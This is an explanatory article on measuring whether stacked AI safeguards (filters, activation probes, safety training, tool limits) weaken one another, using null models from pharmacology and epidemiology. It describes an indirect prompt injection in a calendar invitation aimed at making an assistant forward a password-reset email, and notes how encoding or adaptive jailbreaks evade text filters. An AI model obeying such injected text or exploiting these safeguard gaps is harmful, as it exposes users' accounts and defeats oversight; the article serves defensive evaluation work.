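# How to Test Whether Layered AI Safeguards Undermine Each Other

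## What are layered safeguards, and how could one undermine another?

Layered safeguards are protective measures that an AI developer runs together, so that an attack that gets past one still has to get past the rest. Safety engineers call this defense in depth. It is now the usual way to protect large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, name Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that have adopted it. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs are standard for the most capable models, because safety training alone does not prevent all misuse.

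A safeguard is a single measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. A stack is a set of safeguards deployed together. One safeguard can change the conditions under which another works, so a stack can be less safe than one of its safeguards alone, although developers usually assume otherwise.

### A stack of five safeguards

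Suppose an assistant reads a user's email and manages their calendar. An attacker sends the user an invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward the latest password-reset message to a given address. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions in material that the model processes for someone else.

Five safeguards might prevent this. Safety training has adjusted the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, so that it tends to decline such instructions. An input filter, a separate classifier, checks the invitation's text before the model processes it. An activation probe checks the numbers the model's layers compute as it writes, looking for patterns that accompany harmful responses. An output filter checks the finished response. A tool restriction removes the email-sending function, because the user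 asked only for a summary of the week.

These measures are worth combining because they act at different moments and on different information. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) notes that a filter outside the model is easy to update, but an output filter can judge a response only once it exists, while a probe can act during generation. An attacker can often get past text filters by rephrasing or encoding a request, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends them only as part of a stack that also includes activation probes. An encoded request may look like gibberish to a text filter, but the model has to decode it to comply, which gives a probe something to detect.

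### Attack success and false refusals

The usual measure of protection is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A lower ASR is safer. The usual measure of overblocking is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that go unanswered, whichever safeguard is responsible.

Neither number means much by itself, since an assistant that does nothing has an ASR of zero. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 safeguards for tool-using agents, alone and in combination, on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With one stack of four safeguards, the agent had an ASR of 0.0% but completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 32 when it had no safeguards. (Task completion is a stricter test than the false refusal rate, because an agent can fail a task without refusing it.) The lost usefulness brought little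 extra security. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for that particular stack, its ASR rose to 8.0%, the same as for a stack of two that had completed 31 of the 40 harmless tasks.

False refusals also add up. Two filters that each block 5% of harmless requests will together block between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, provided that neither affects the other. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed seven safeguards around freely downloadable chat models. From each safeguard's separate results, they calculated a false refusal rate of 0.60 for the whole stack, but they measured 0.83. Safeguards can therefore interfere with each other's handling of harmless requests as well as attacks. If a stack's ASR falls while its false refusals rise, it may simply have become stricter, which an operator could have achieved by tightening one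 filter.

### The four measurements that a pair needs

To find out how safeguards A and B combine, an evaluator has to measure the system with neither, A alone, B alone and both, keeping the model, attacks, harmless requests and grading the same. Chen and colleagues' results include all four measurements for two simple safeguards. One adds delimiters, which show the model where outside text begins and ends. The other, a tool filter, limits the tools available for a task.

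| Safeguards present | Attacks that succeeded (of 240) | ASR | Harmless tasks completed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32 | 13.3% | 32 |
| Delimiters alone | 27 | 11.2% | 37 |
| Tool filter alone | 10 | 4.2% | 21 |
| Both | 1 | 0.4% | 31 |

If we had only the first and last rows, the fall from 32 successes to 1 would look like the combined effect of both safeguards, even if one had caused all of it. Without the first row, we couldn't tell how much effect either safeguard has. With all four rows, we can ask whether one success in 240 is better or worse than the separate results would lead us to expect.

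Answering it requires a null model, a rule that predicts a stack's result from its members' separate results by assuming they do not interact. Delimiters alone let through 27/32 attacks and the tool filter alone let through 10/32. If each safeguard let through the same fraction whether or not the other was present, about eight attacks should have beaten the pair. Only one did, so the pair shows synergy, meaning it protects more than the null model predicts, though the counts are small. The last column shows something similar. Compared with the agent with neither safeguard, the agent completed 11 fewer tasks with the tool filter alone but only one fewer with both safeguards.

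The "absent" condition is harder to arrange for a safeguard trained into the model's weights. It requires a copy of the model from before that training, which a developer can keep but an outside evaluator may not have access to.

### Four results that are easy to confuse

Suppose an evaluator runs the same 100 attack prompts in every condition, and 80 succeed with no safeguards, 20 with A alone, and 40 with B alone. The rule above predicts 10 successes against the stack (80 × 1/4 × 1/2). The table gives four invented outcomes. Its fourth column of numbers shows how many prompts succeed both against A alone and against B alone.

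| Outcome | Neither | A alone | B alone | Beat each one separately | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Co-failure | 80 | 20 | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| Antagonism | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| Reversal | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Diminishing returns are harmless. B stops 40 attacks on its own but only 10 more when added to A, because A already stops the other 30. B still halves the number of attacks that get past A, as the rule predicts.

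Co-failure means that two safeguards fail on the same input, whether or not either affects the other. Here 18 of the 20 prompts that get past A also get past B, so adding B prevents only two attacks, but the stack is no worse than A alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second safeguard lowers the ASR as long as it blocks anything the first one lets through, however strongly their failures correlate.

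In antagonism, the stack protects less than the null model predicts. Only 10 prompts beat both safeguards when each is tested alone, yet 18 beat the two together. Running them together therefore lets through at least eight attacks that A or B alone would have stopped. The operator is still slightly better off with B than without it.

The rows for co-failure and antagonism have the same four totals: 80, 20, 40 and 18. An evaluator who has only the four success rates cannot tell them apart, and a null model that assumes unrelated failures will flag both. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs the results for each prompt. A single run per prompt will still misclassify some prompts, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries.

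Reversal, the strongest form of antagonism, occurs when adding a safeguard makes the system less safe. For example, safeguard A alone might let 20 attacks through, B alone 40, and the two together 30. A team that started with B and then added A would see successful attacks fall from 40 to 30 and have no reason to suspect that A alone would be safer.

Chen and colleagues found that adding a third safeguard to the delimiters and the tool filter increased successful attacks from 1 to 8 out of 240. The third safeguard was a cleaner, which deletes command-like text from whatever a tool returns. It had been deleting the delimiters along with the suspicious text, and once the researchers preserved the delimiters, no attack succeeded. Eight is a small number, but the success of the fix makes the explanation much more convincing.

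### Side effects on other risks

A safeguard can reduce the risk it targets but increase another. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models before and after they received a safeguard for safety, privacy or fairness. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, a risk that the safeguard did not target changed by a statistically significant amount, usually upward. In one model, training against harmful answers made it 60% easier to extract private email addresses. These comparisons measure a model only with and without one safeguard, so they don't show how two safeguards combine.

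*Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows why the distinction matters. A small Llama model gave harmful responses to 65% of a set of dangerous prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of safety training on pairs of better and worse answers, cut this to 47%. The researchers also tested RMU, a method for making a model forget specified information, as a privacy safeguard. Applied alone, RMU left the rate of harmful responses almost unchanged, at 64%. Applied after DPO, it raised the rate from 47% to 52%. RMU therefore reversed part of DPO's safety gain, which testing RMU alone would not have revealed. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the case illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how often this pair of safeguards behaves this way.

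### Routes to interference

A later safeguard can overwrite an earlier one in the model's weights, as RMU seems to have reversed part of DPO's effect. One safeguard can also remove the signal that another relies on. For example, a probe fitted to a model's activations may fail after further training changes them, which is why *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests old probes on updated models. One safeguard can also change the text that another receives, as the cleaner did when it deleted the delimiters.

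A cruder problem arises when one safeguard controls whether another runs. An early design in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) used a classifier to pick out risky prompts. Only those prompts received the next safeguard, which included a reminder of the model's safety obligations, so that harmless prompts could skip it. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts, which then went to the model without that protection. The final design applies the reminder to every request.

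### What the Swiss cheese model assumes

Defense in depth is much older than language models, and most people know it from a picture of Swiss cheese. The psychologist James Reason wanted to explain accidents in hospitals and industry without blaming whoever made the last mistake. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared a system's defenses to slices of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the idea to a pub in 1987, where John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. The planes came from the nuclear industry's practice of placing several barriers between a fault and a catastrophe.

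In this picture, the holes align by chance, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. That suits a hospital better than an AI system, where an attacker may try thousands of prompts to find a path through every slice.

Larouzee and Le Coze also review a more basic objection from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that the model assumes independent barriers. Sidney Dekker made a similar complaint about independent subsystems. Reason's own text is less naive than the drawing, which is what people remember. He describes design and management decisions that leave lasting weaknesses in a system's defenses, and he notes that the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another.

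"Independent" covers two claims about safeguards. The first is that different safeguards fail in different cases. Dung and Mai show how much this matters with an example of ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001 if their failures are unrelated, but 0.1 if their failures coincide perfectly. Even with perfect overlap, ten safeguards protect as well as one. The other claim is that adding a safeguard leaves the existing ones working as before. If that is false, ten safeguards can protect less well than nine.

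## What result should we expect if two safeguards do not interact?

Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time against an undefended model, 40% with safeguard A, 20% with safeguard B and 15% with both. The pair is safer than either safeguard alone. But B alone stops three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and if it also stopped three quarters of those that get past A, only 10% would succeed against the pair. We can't say whether A and B are antagonistic until we choose a null model, which predicts the result if they don't interact. The usual candidates predict success rates ranging from 20% to below zero.

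### Four predictions for the same stack

In the formulas below, *n* is the ASR with neither safeguard, *a* is the ASR with A alone, and *b* is the ASR with B alone. An attack's odds of success are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure.

| Null model | Predicted ASR of the stack | In the example | Verdict on the measured 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive risk reduction | *a* + *b* − *n* | −0.20 | Antagonism, but no result could match |
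| Additive log-odds | the ASR whose odds are odds(*a*) × odds(*b*) / odds(*n*) | 0.04 | Antagonism |
| Bliss independence | *a* × *b* / *n* | 0.10 | Antagonism |
| Highest single agent | the smaller of *a* and *b* | 0.20 | A useful gain |

Additive risk reduction assumes that each safeguard lowers the attack success rate by the same number of percentage points whether or not the other is present. A lowers it by 40 points and B by 60, so together they should lower it by 100. But the rate is only 80% without safeguards, so even stopping every attack would lower it by just 80 points.

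Bliss independence assumes that a safeguard lets through the same fraction of attacks whether or not the other safeguard is present. A common mistake is to multiply the two ASRs directly, which gives 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. This counts the undefended model's own resistance twice, because both ASRs already include the 20% of attacks that fail with no safeguards. Dividing by *n* corrects for this and gives the 0.10 above (0.08 / 0.80).

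Additivity of log-odds is the least intuitive of the four, but evaluators can adopt it without noticing. The odds of success are 4 for the undefended model, 2/3 with A and 1/4 with B, so A divides the odds by 6 and B divides them by 16. If both effects carried over to the stack, they would divide the odds by 96, leaving an ASR of 0.04. An ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, builds in this assumption unless the analyst adds an interaction term. That term measures the departure from additive log-odds, not from Bliss.

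The choice between these rules can change whether we conclude that the safeguards interact. Suppose the stack's ASR had been exactly 0.10, as Bliss predicts. Its odds would be 1/9, whereas additive log-odds predicts 1/24. With enough data, a logistic regression would show a clear antagonistic interaction, even though the safeguards' effects multiply perfectly. The rules agree when success is rare, as *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains. For example, with ASRs of 0.008, 0.004 and 0.002, both predict about 0.001 for the stack. They diverge most for weakly defended models, which are the ones outside researchers can most easily test.

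To test Bliss, an analyst can model the logarithm of the ASR instead of the log-odds. VanderWeele and Knol warn that such models often fail to converge once they include other variables, because nothing keeps the predicted probabilities below 1. If there are only four conditions to compare, the analyst can test Bliss with a calculator instead of fitting a model.

The highest-single-agent rule simply compares the stack with its best member. If the stack does worse, the result is a reversal.

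### What each rule assumes about overlap

If neither safeguard affects the other, the stack stops every attack that A or B would have stopped alone. Its risk reduction depends on how far those two sets of attacks overlap, and falls between the highest single agent and additive risk reduction.

Suppose 80 of 100 attack prompts succeed against the undefended model. Alone, A stops 40 of these and B stops 60. If B stops everything that A stops, 20 attacks get through, which is the highest-single-agent prediction. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, none get through. The additive rule assumes no overlap, which is impossible here because 40 and 60 total more than 80. If the safeguards' failures are unrelated, 10 attacks get through, which is the Bliss prediction.

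Two safeguards that do not interact could produce any result between 0 and 0.20, and 0.15 is well inside that range. The 0.15 may reflect Bliss antagonism, but co-failure alone could explain it.

If a filter always gives the same answer, running it a second time on the same text will stop nothing that the first pass let through. If one pass cuts successful attacks from 80 to 40, two passes also leave 40. The Bliss rule predicts 20, so it would classify the two passes as antagonistic.

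A result outside the range is more informative. When Chen and colleagues combined delimiters with a tool filter, only one attack succeeded. Bliss and log-odds both predict about 8, the highest single agent rule predicts 10 and the additive rule predicts 5. All four rules therefore indicate synergy. Even if the two safeguards blocked entirely different attacks, five would have succeeded, so at least four attacks must have beaten each safeguard separately but failed against the pair. This assumes that neither safeguard lets in attacks that the bare agent resists, and that repeated runs would give the same results, which is a strong assumption with counts this small.

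The choice of rule also hardly matters when one safeguard does almost nothing alone, as with the unlearning method RMU, which Meng and colleagues applied after DPO safety training. All four rules predict a harmful response rate of 45% to 47% for the two together, below the measured 52%.

### Pharmacology's long argument

For about a century, pharmacologists have disagreed about what "no interaction" means. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024) traces the dispute to Wilhelm Frei, who noticed that "additive" could mean adding two drugs' doses or adding their effects. The two give the same answer only if a drug's effect rises in a straight line with its dose. Siegfried Loewe later developed the dose-based version, now called Loewe additivity. It has a counterpart for safeguards only if their strength can be adjusted.

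*The toxicity of poisons applied jointly* (Bliss, 1939) sorts joint poisoning into three types. In one of them, the poisons act "independently and diversely", and an organism's chance of surviving both is its chance of surviving one times its chance of surviving the other. Applied to safeguards, an attack's chance of getting past both is its chance of getting past one times its chance of getting past the other. Nyhoegen and colleagues point out that Bliss proposed this rule for poisons that act in different ways, while Loewe had in mind drugs with the same site of action. Later writers still treated the two approaches as rivals.

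One of those writers was William Greco, whose 1995 review with colleagues sorted the field's methods into 13 approaches. They favored Loewe's rule because of a thought experiment in which a researcher means to add a second drug but accidentally adds more of the first. A sound null model should show no interaction between a drug and itself, but Bliss fails that test, as it did with the duplicated filter. Bliss is still a reasonable expectation for safeguards that work in different ways, but a poor one for two filters trained on similar data.

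In 1992, researchers from the competing camps met in Saariselkä, Finland, and agreed to stop trying to pick one best reference model. Instead, anyone who claimed synergy or antagonism would have to name the model they used, as in "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe antagonism". In *What is synergy?*, Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015) think this agreement left the practical problem unsolved. Researchers still tended to prefer whichever model predicted the weaker combined effect, since that made synergy easier to find. With the example's results, a developer could likewise truthfully claim synergy over the highest single agent, while a critic could truthfully claim Bliss antagonism.

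Tang and colleagues propose treating "no interaction" as a range. They count a combination as non-interacting if it beats its best member but falls short of both the Bliss and Loewe predictions, and as antagonistic only if it does worse than its best member. There is no Loewe prediction without adjustable doses, but if we use Bliss alone as the upper limit, the example's 0.15 falls in the non-interacting range, between 0.10 and 0.20. This matches the argument from overlap, at least on the antagonistic side. However, the range does not distinguish harmless overlap from real but moderate interference.

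Even naming the model may not be enough, so an evaluator should print the formula next to the name. A 2026 study of two plant extracts, *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, reports a "Bliss" score and describes the model as multiplicative, but its formula adds the two effects and subtracts the control, which is the rule that gave −0.20 above.

### Why there is always an interaction on some scale

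Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about the causes of disease. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combination looks far worse than expected if we add the separate increases to the baseline risk, which predicts 1.5%, but milder than expected if we multiply the risk ratios, which predicts 5.8%.

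Whenever both safeguards work, at least one of the two rules must show an interaction. If *s* is the measured ASR of a stack, no interaction means *s* = *a* + *b* − *n* under the additive rule and *s* × *n* = *a* × *b* under Bliss. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (*n* − *a*)(*n* − *b*) = 0, which is true only if at least one safeguard has no effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is "relatively uninteresting", since it means only that both factors have an effect.

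Reversals do not have this problem. If B lowers the ASR of an undefended model but raises it when A is present, no change of scale will make the two effects equal, because they go in opposite directions. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, makes the same exception for risk factors that harm one group and protect another.

The choice of scale depends partly on its purpose. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued for judging interactions between causes by their departure from additivity. According to *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020), reporting guidelines from 2007 described a consensus that the additive scale was better for public health and clinical decisions. In the lung cancer data, for example, removing asbestos from the surroundings of 1,000 smokers would prevent about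 36 cancers, compared with about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers. Judging by risk ratios would wrongly give priority to non-smokers, because asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by only 4.7.

In practice, few studies report interaction on the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61% assessed interaction but only one reported it on that scale. They attribute this to convenience, since standard programs for logistic regression print the multiplicative measure automatically. AI evaluators who use the same programs will also get the multiplicative measure by default.

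They also need to interpret the sign correctly. In the example, the additive interaction (*s* − *a* − *b* + *n*) is +0.35. Epidemiologists call this a positive interaction, but here it means that more attacks succeed than the rule predicts, so the safeguards provide less protection than expected.

### Drug combinations that work without synergy

Layered safeguards can be worth having even if they never help each other. The best evidence comes from cancer treatment, where doctors often give several drugs at once. When a combination beat its separate drugs in a trial, researchers generally called it additive or synergistic. In *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability without Drug Additivity*, Palmer and Sorger (2017) tested a simpler explanation. Patients differ in which drug works for them, so a combination gives each patient more than one chance of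 getting a drug that works. Under this "independent drug action", each patient benefits only from the drug that works better against their tumor.

To test it, Palmer and Sorger took trial results for each drug alone and gave every simulated patient a response to each. They kept the better of the two responses and compared the simulated outcomes with real trials of the combination. One pair was ipilimumab and nivolumab, two immunotherapies for melanoma. The median time before the cancer progressed was about 3 months on ipilimumab and 7 on nivolumab. The simulation predicted 14 months for the combination, and the actual median in the trial was a little over 12. The match improved when they assumed a weak correlation between patients' responses to the two drugs.

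Independent action was enough to explain the benefit of about two thirds of the combinations they examined. The rest did better than independent action predicted. Bevacizumab, for example, added about two months more than expected when doctors combined it with chemotherapy for ovarian or colorectal cancer.

Later work supports the general finding. In *Computationally predicting clinical drug combination efficacy with cancer cell line screens*, Ling and Huang (2020) used independent action to predict which of 26 first-line treatment trials would show a significant improvement, and were right more than 84% of the time. *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer* (2023) used a model that predicts slightly more benefit, because it also counts some from each patient's weaker drug. Of the combinations that US regulators approved for advanced cancers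 between 1995 and 2020, 95% did no better than this model predicted.

Independent action applies the highest-single-agent rule to each patient separately, but across a population it can produce the Bliss result. In the melanoma trial, tumors shrank by at least 30% in 24% of patients on ipilimumab and 54% on nivolumab. If those responses were unrelated, and each patient got only the better one, 1 − (0.76 × 0.46) = 65% of patients would respond, even though neither drug helped the other in any patient. In the same way, if a stack meets the Bliss prediction of 0.10, that shows only that its safeguards don't fail together more often than chance would suggest, not that they cooperate.

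Palmer and Sorger also found that a drug combination could remain beneficial despite a fair amount of antagonism. In one simulation, they cut the effective dose of each drug to about two thirds, equivalent to the drugs weakening each other in every patient. Because responses to the two drugs were uncorrelated, the combination still beat a single full-strength drug across the population. Similarly, A could weaken B on many prompts and the pair could still have a lower ASR than either safeguard alone. A developer who checks only that the stack beats its best member would miss the interference and the chance to fix it.

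### Attacks vary like patients, but attackers adapt

The comparison with patients works well for a fixed set of attacks. A request in code may get past a text filter but not a probe, while another attack may get past the probe but not the filter. Evaluators have an advantage over doctors because they can send the same prompt to every version of a system. A patient can't go back and take a different first treatment, so Palmer and Sorger had to estimate correlations from mice carrying pieces of human tumors, where researchers could try many drugs on copies of the same tumor.

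The comparison with cancer treatment weakens when attackers can choose their prompts. An attacker who finds a prompt that beats the stack can reuse and share it, whereas patients do not choose tumors to defeat a treatment. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If each new prompt has an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is 80%, compared with 89% for B alone at 20% per prompt. Adding the second safeguard therefore cuts the ASR by a quarter but this attacker's overall chance of success by only a tenth.

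Bacteria are a closer parallel because they adapt to drugs. Drug combinations have been the standard treatment for tuberculosis for more than 70 years because a bacterium ideally needs a separate mutation to resist each drug. Nyhoegen and colleagues modeled treatments with non-interacting drugs and kept the total dose constant, much as a developer might keep the false refusal rate constant while adding safeguards. Combinations almost always limited resistance better than one drug. A third or fourth drug helped against bacteria with high mutation rates, but otherwise added little or made things worse.

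That model assumes that no single mutation defeats two drugs. For safeguards, the equivalent assumption would be that no single trick beats both A and B. But attackers deliberately look for such tricks, whereas mutations arise by chance, which makes Bliss a less reliable forecast for safeguards. Failures may be unrelated across a random sample of prompts and still coincide on the prompts that an attacker finds.

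The highest-single-agent limit is more reliable. If the safeguards don't affect each other, any attack that beats the pair would also beat each one alone, so an equally capable attacker should do no better against the pair than against its best member. But the attackers must be equally capable in every condition. If an evaluator tests A and B with an old list of prompts and then writes new attacks for the stack, the stack's ASR may be higher than both A's and B's even if the safeguards don't interact.

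### Choosing a null model for a decision

A team deciding whether to run both safeguards or only the better one needs the highest single agent baseline, which compares the pair with the better safeguard alone. The decision does not depend on whether the pair meets a theoretical prediction. In the example, adding A to B lowers the ASR from 0.20 to 0.15, and the team can weigh that reduction against any extra false refusals, delay and cost.

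Bliss matters when someone wants to calculate a stack's safety from separate tests of each safeguard. A developer who did so here would predict 100 successful attacks per 1,000 and get 150. Bliss is also the natural starting point when each safeguard acts on whatever the previous one let through. *Annual Research Review* defends a multiplicative model of developmental disorders on similar grounds, since early risks create a vulnerable group on which later ones act. But matching the Bliss prediction doesn't prove that the safeguards don't interact, because interference on some prompts can cancel out an unusually small overlap on others.

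The additive scale is the useful one for deciding where to put a scarce safeguard, even though its prediction for the stack was impossible. Suppose B is a team of human reviewers who can cover only one of two products. Both products receive the same number of attacks, but only one already has A. The reviewers would prevent 60 successful attacks per 100 attempts on the product without A, but 25 per 100 on the product with it. The difference, 35 per 100 attempts, is the additive interaction of 0.35.

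Log-odds are mainly convenient for larger analyses that cover many models, attack types and safeguards, because they keep every predicted ASR between 0 and 1. The analyst should convert the results back into ASRs before calling a stack antagonistic.

If the stack's ASR falls between the limits set by overlap, we need the results for each prompt to tell whether A stops B from working, because we can't determine this from any of the four rules.

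## Do safeguards that look different fail on the same attacks?

If neither of two safeguards affects the other, the ASR of the pair depends on how often both fail on the same attack. Safeguards that examine different things, such as a text filter and an activation probe, can still fail on the same attacks, though developers tend to expect otherwise. In an experiment in the 1980s, programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than software engineers had expected. Some inputs are harder than others for every program, and such differences in difficulty also explain much of the overlap that researchers have measured between safeguards.

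### From a correlation to a joint breach rate

Each attack scores 1 against a safeguard if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average scores against two safeguards are their ASRs, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product of an attack's two scores is 1 only if it beats both safeguards, so the average product is the joint breach rate, the share of attacks that beat both.

The covariance of the two scores is the joint breach rate minus *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

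joint breach rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose again that 40% of attacks succeed against A and 20% against B. The square root is about 0.196. If *ρ* = 0, the joint breach rate is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. If *ρ* = 0.5, the rate is 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.196 = 0.178. Adding A to B therefore stops 12 more attacks in every 100 when *ρ* = 0, but only about 2 more when *ρ* = 0.5.

The correlation cannot exceed 0.61 in this example, because the pair cannot let through more than the 20% of attacks that B lets through. This maximum depends on the two ASRs, so it is hard to compare correlations between pairs of different strengths.

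Zero correlation also differs slightly from Bliss independence, which predicted 0.10 for this pair. The 20% of attacks that fail even without safeguards fail against both A and B, so the correlation would be about 0.10 even if the safeguards' own failures were unrelated.

### How difficulty produces shared failures

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a voting system compares the outputs, so the majority can overrule a faulty version. The idea dates from 1978. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

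The best-known test of that assumption is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

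Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect this on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave similar answers.

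A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) had shown why programs might fail together even if their programmers never communicated. The model gives every input *x* a difficulty *θ*(*x*), the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally difficult.

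The same reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose two safeguards each let through 70% of one half of the attacks and 10% of the other half, so that each has an ASR of 40%. Within each half, their failures are independent. Both safeguards fail on 25% of all attacks, the average of 49% and 1%, instead of the 16% that multiplying the ASRs would give. Their failures have a correlation of 0.375, even though neither safeguard interferes with the other. An attack that beats the first safeguard probably comes from the half that both usually miss, so it is more likely to beat the second one too.

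The error can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs in which a program fails 0.58% of the time on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.003% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the programs to be written by different methods, each with its own pattern of which inputs are difficult. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that defeat one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. This might happen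 with a text filter and a probe if encoding a request hides it from the filter but makes it more obvious to the probe.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application, and conclude that engineers have to measure dependence. They also warn that the most different method is not always the best one to add. In the example with A and B, suppose a third safeguard, C, has an ASR of 20% and a correlation of 0.2 with B. B and C together let through 7.2% of attacks, while A and B, whose failures are unrelated, let through 8%. C is the better addition to B because its lower ASR outweighs the overlap in their failures.

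Using several programs still improved reliability on average, even though the programs shared some failures. Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson tried every possible group of three programs, using the majority vote as the output. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as the single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

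### An experiment with seven safeguards

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published an experiment testing whether seven safeguards fail on the same attacks. They used 100 harmful requests and two chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Their main attack puts fluent framing sentences before each request and repeatedly recombines them, keeping the versions most likely to make the model comply. The attacker knows which safeguard it faces. The researchers ran the attack three times against each safeguard and three times against the undefended model.

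The table gives the results for Vicuna. For the last column, the researchers sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard and counted how often the user would have received the undefended model's exact response.

| Safeguard | What it does | ASR | Responses unchanged (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 800 |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and responses with a separate model | 0.03 | 14 |
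| Perturbation aggregator | Runs four copies of the prompt with some characters changed, and follows the majority | 0.65 | 0 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the chat model finds improbable | 0.72 | 800 |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies activations from a middle layer | 0.73 | 770 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for strange strings without using a model | 0.74 | 793 |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies activations from an early layer | 0.75 | 800 |
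| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 3 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that evaluators could easily confuse. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past both safeguards when an attacker writes new prompts for each one. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which the correlation formula describes. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards combined.

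None of these determines the others. For example, an attacker might find one wording of a request that gets past A and another that gets past B, but none that gets past both. Both safeguards then fail on the same request, but never on the same prompt.

### The same attack run twice

For the first quantity, the safeguard pairs showed no sign of sharing more vulnerable requests than two runs with no safeguard at all. The correlations between the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. In the control, which compared separate runs of the attack against the undefended model, the correlation averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five pairs exceeded the control's average, by at most 0.026. Without this control, the pairs' correlations would have suggested large shared blind spots.

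Most of the correlation came from differences in the difficulty of requests, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often the attack got the undefended model to comply with it. Holding difficulty constant reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. They also fitted a model in which difficulty was the only thing the safeguards shared. It predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

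Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110. The guard blocked nearly everything, so there were too few failures for these low correlations to be strong evidence that it complements the other safeguards.

The automated grader that decided whether each attack had succeeded added noise of its own. When it judged the same response twice, it changed its verdict 4.7% of the time. In one run, two sets of its judgments on identical responses had a correlation of 0.926, which is effectively the highest correlation that any comparison between safeguards could reach.

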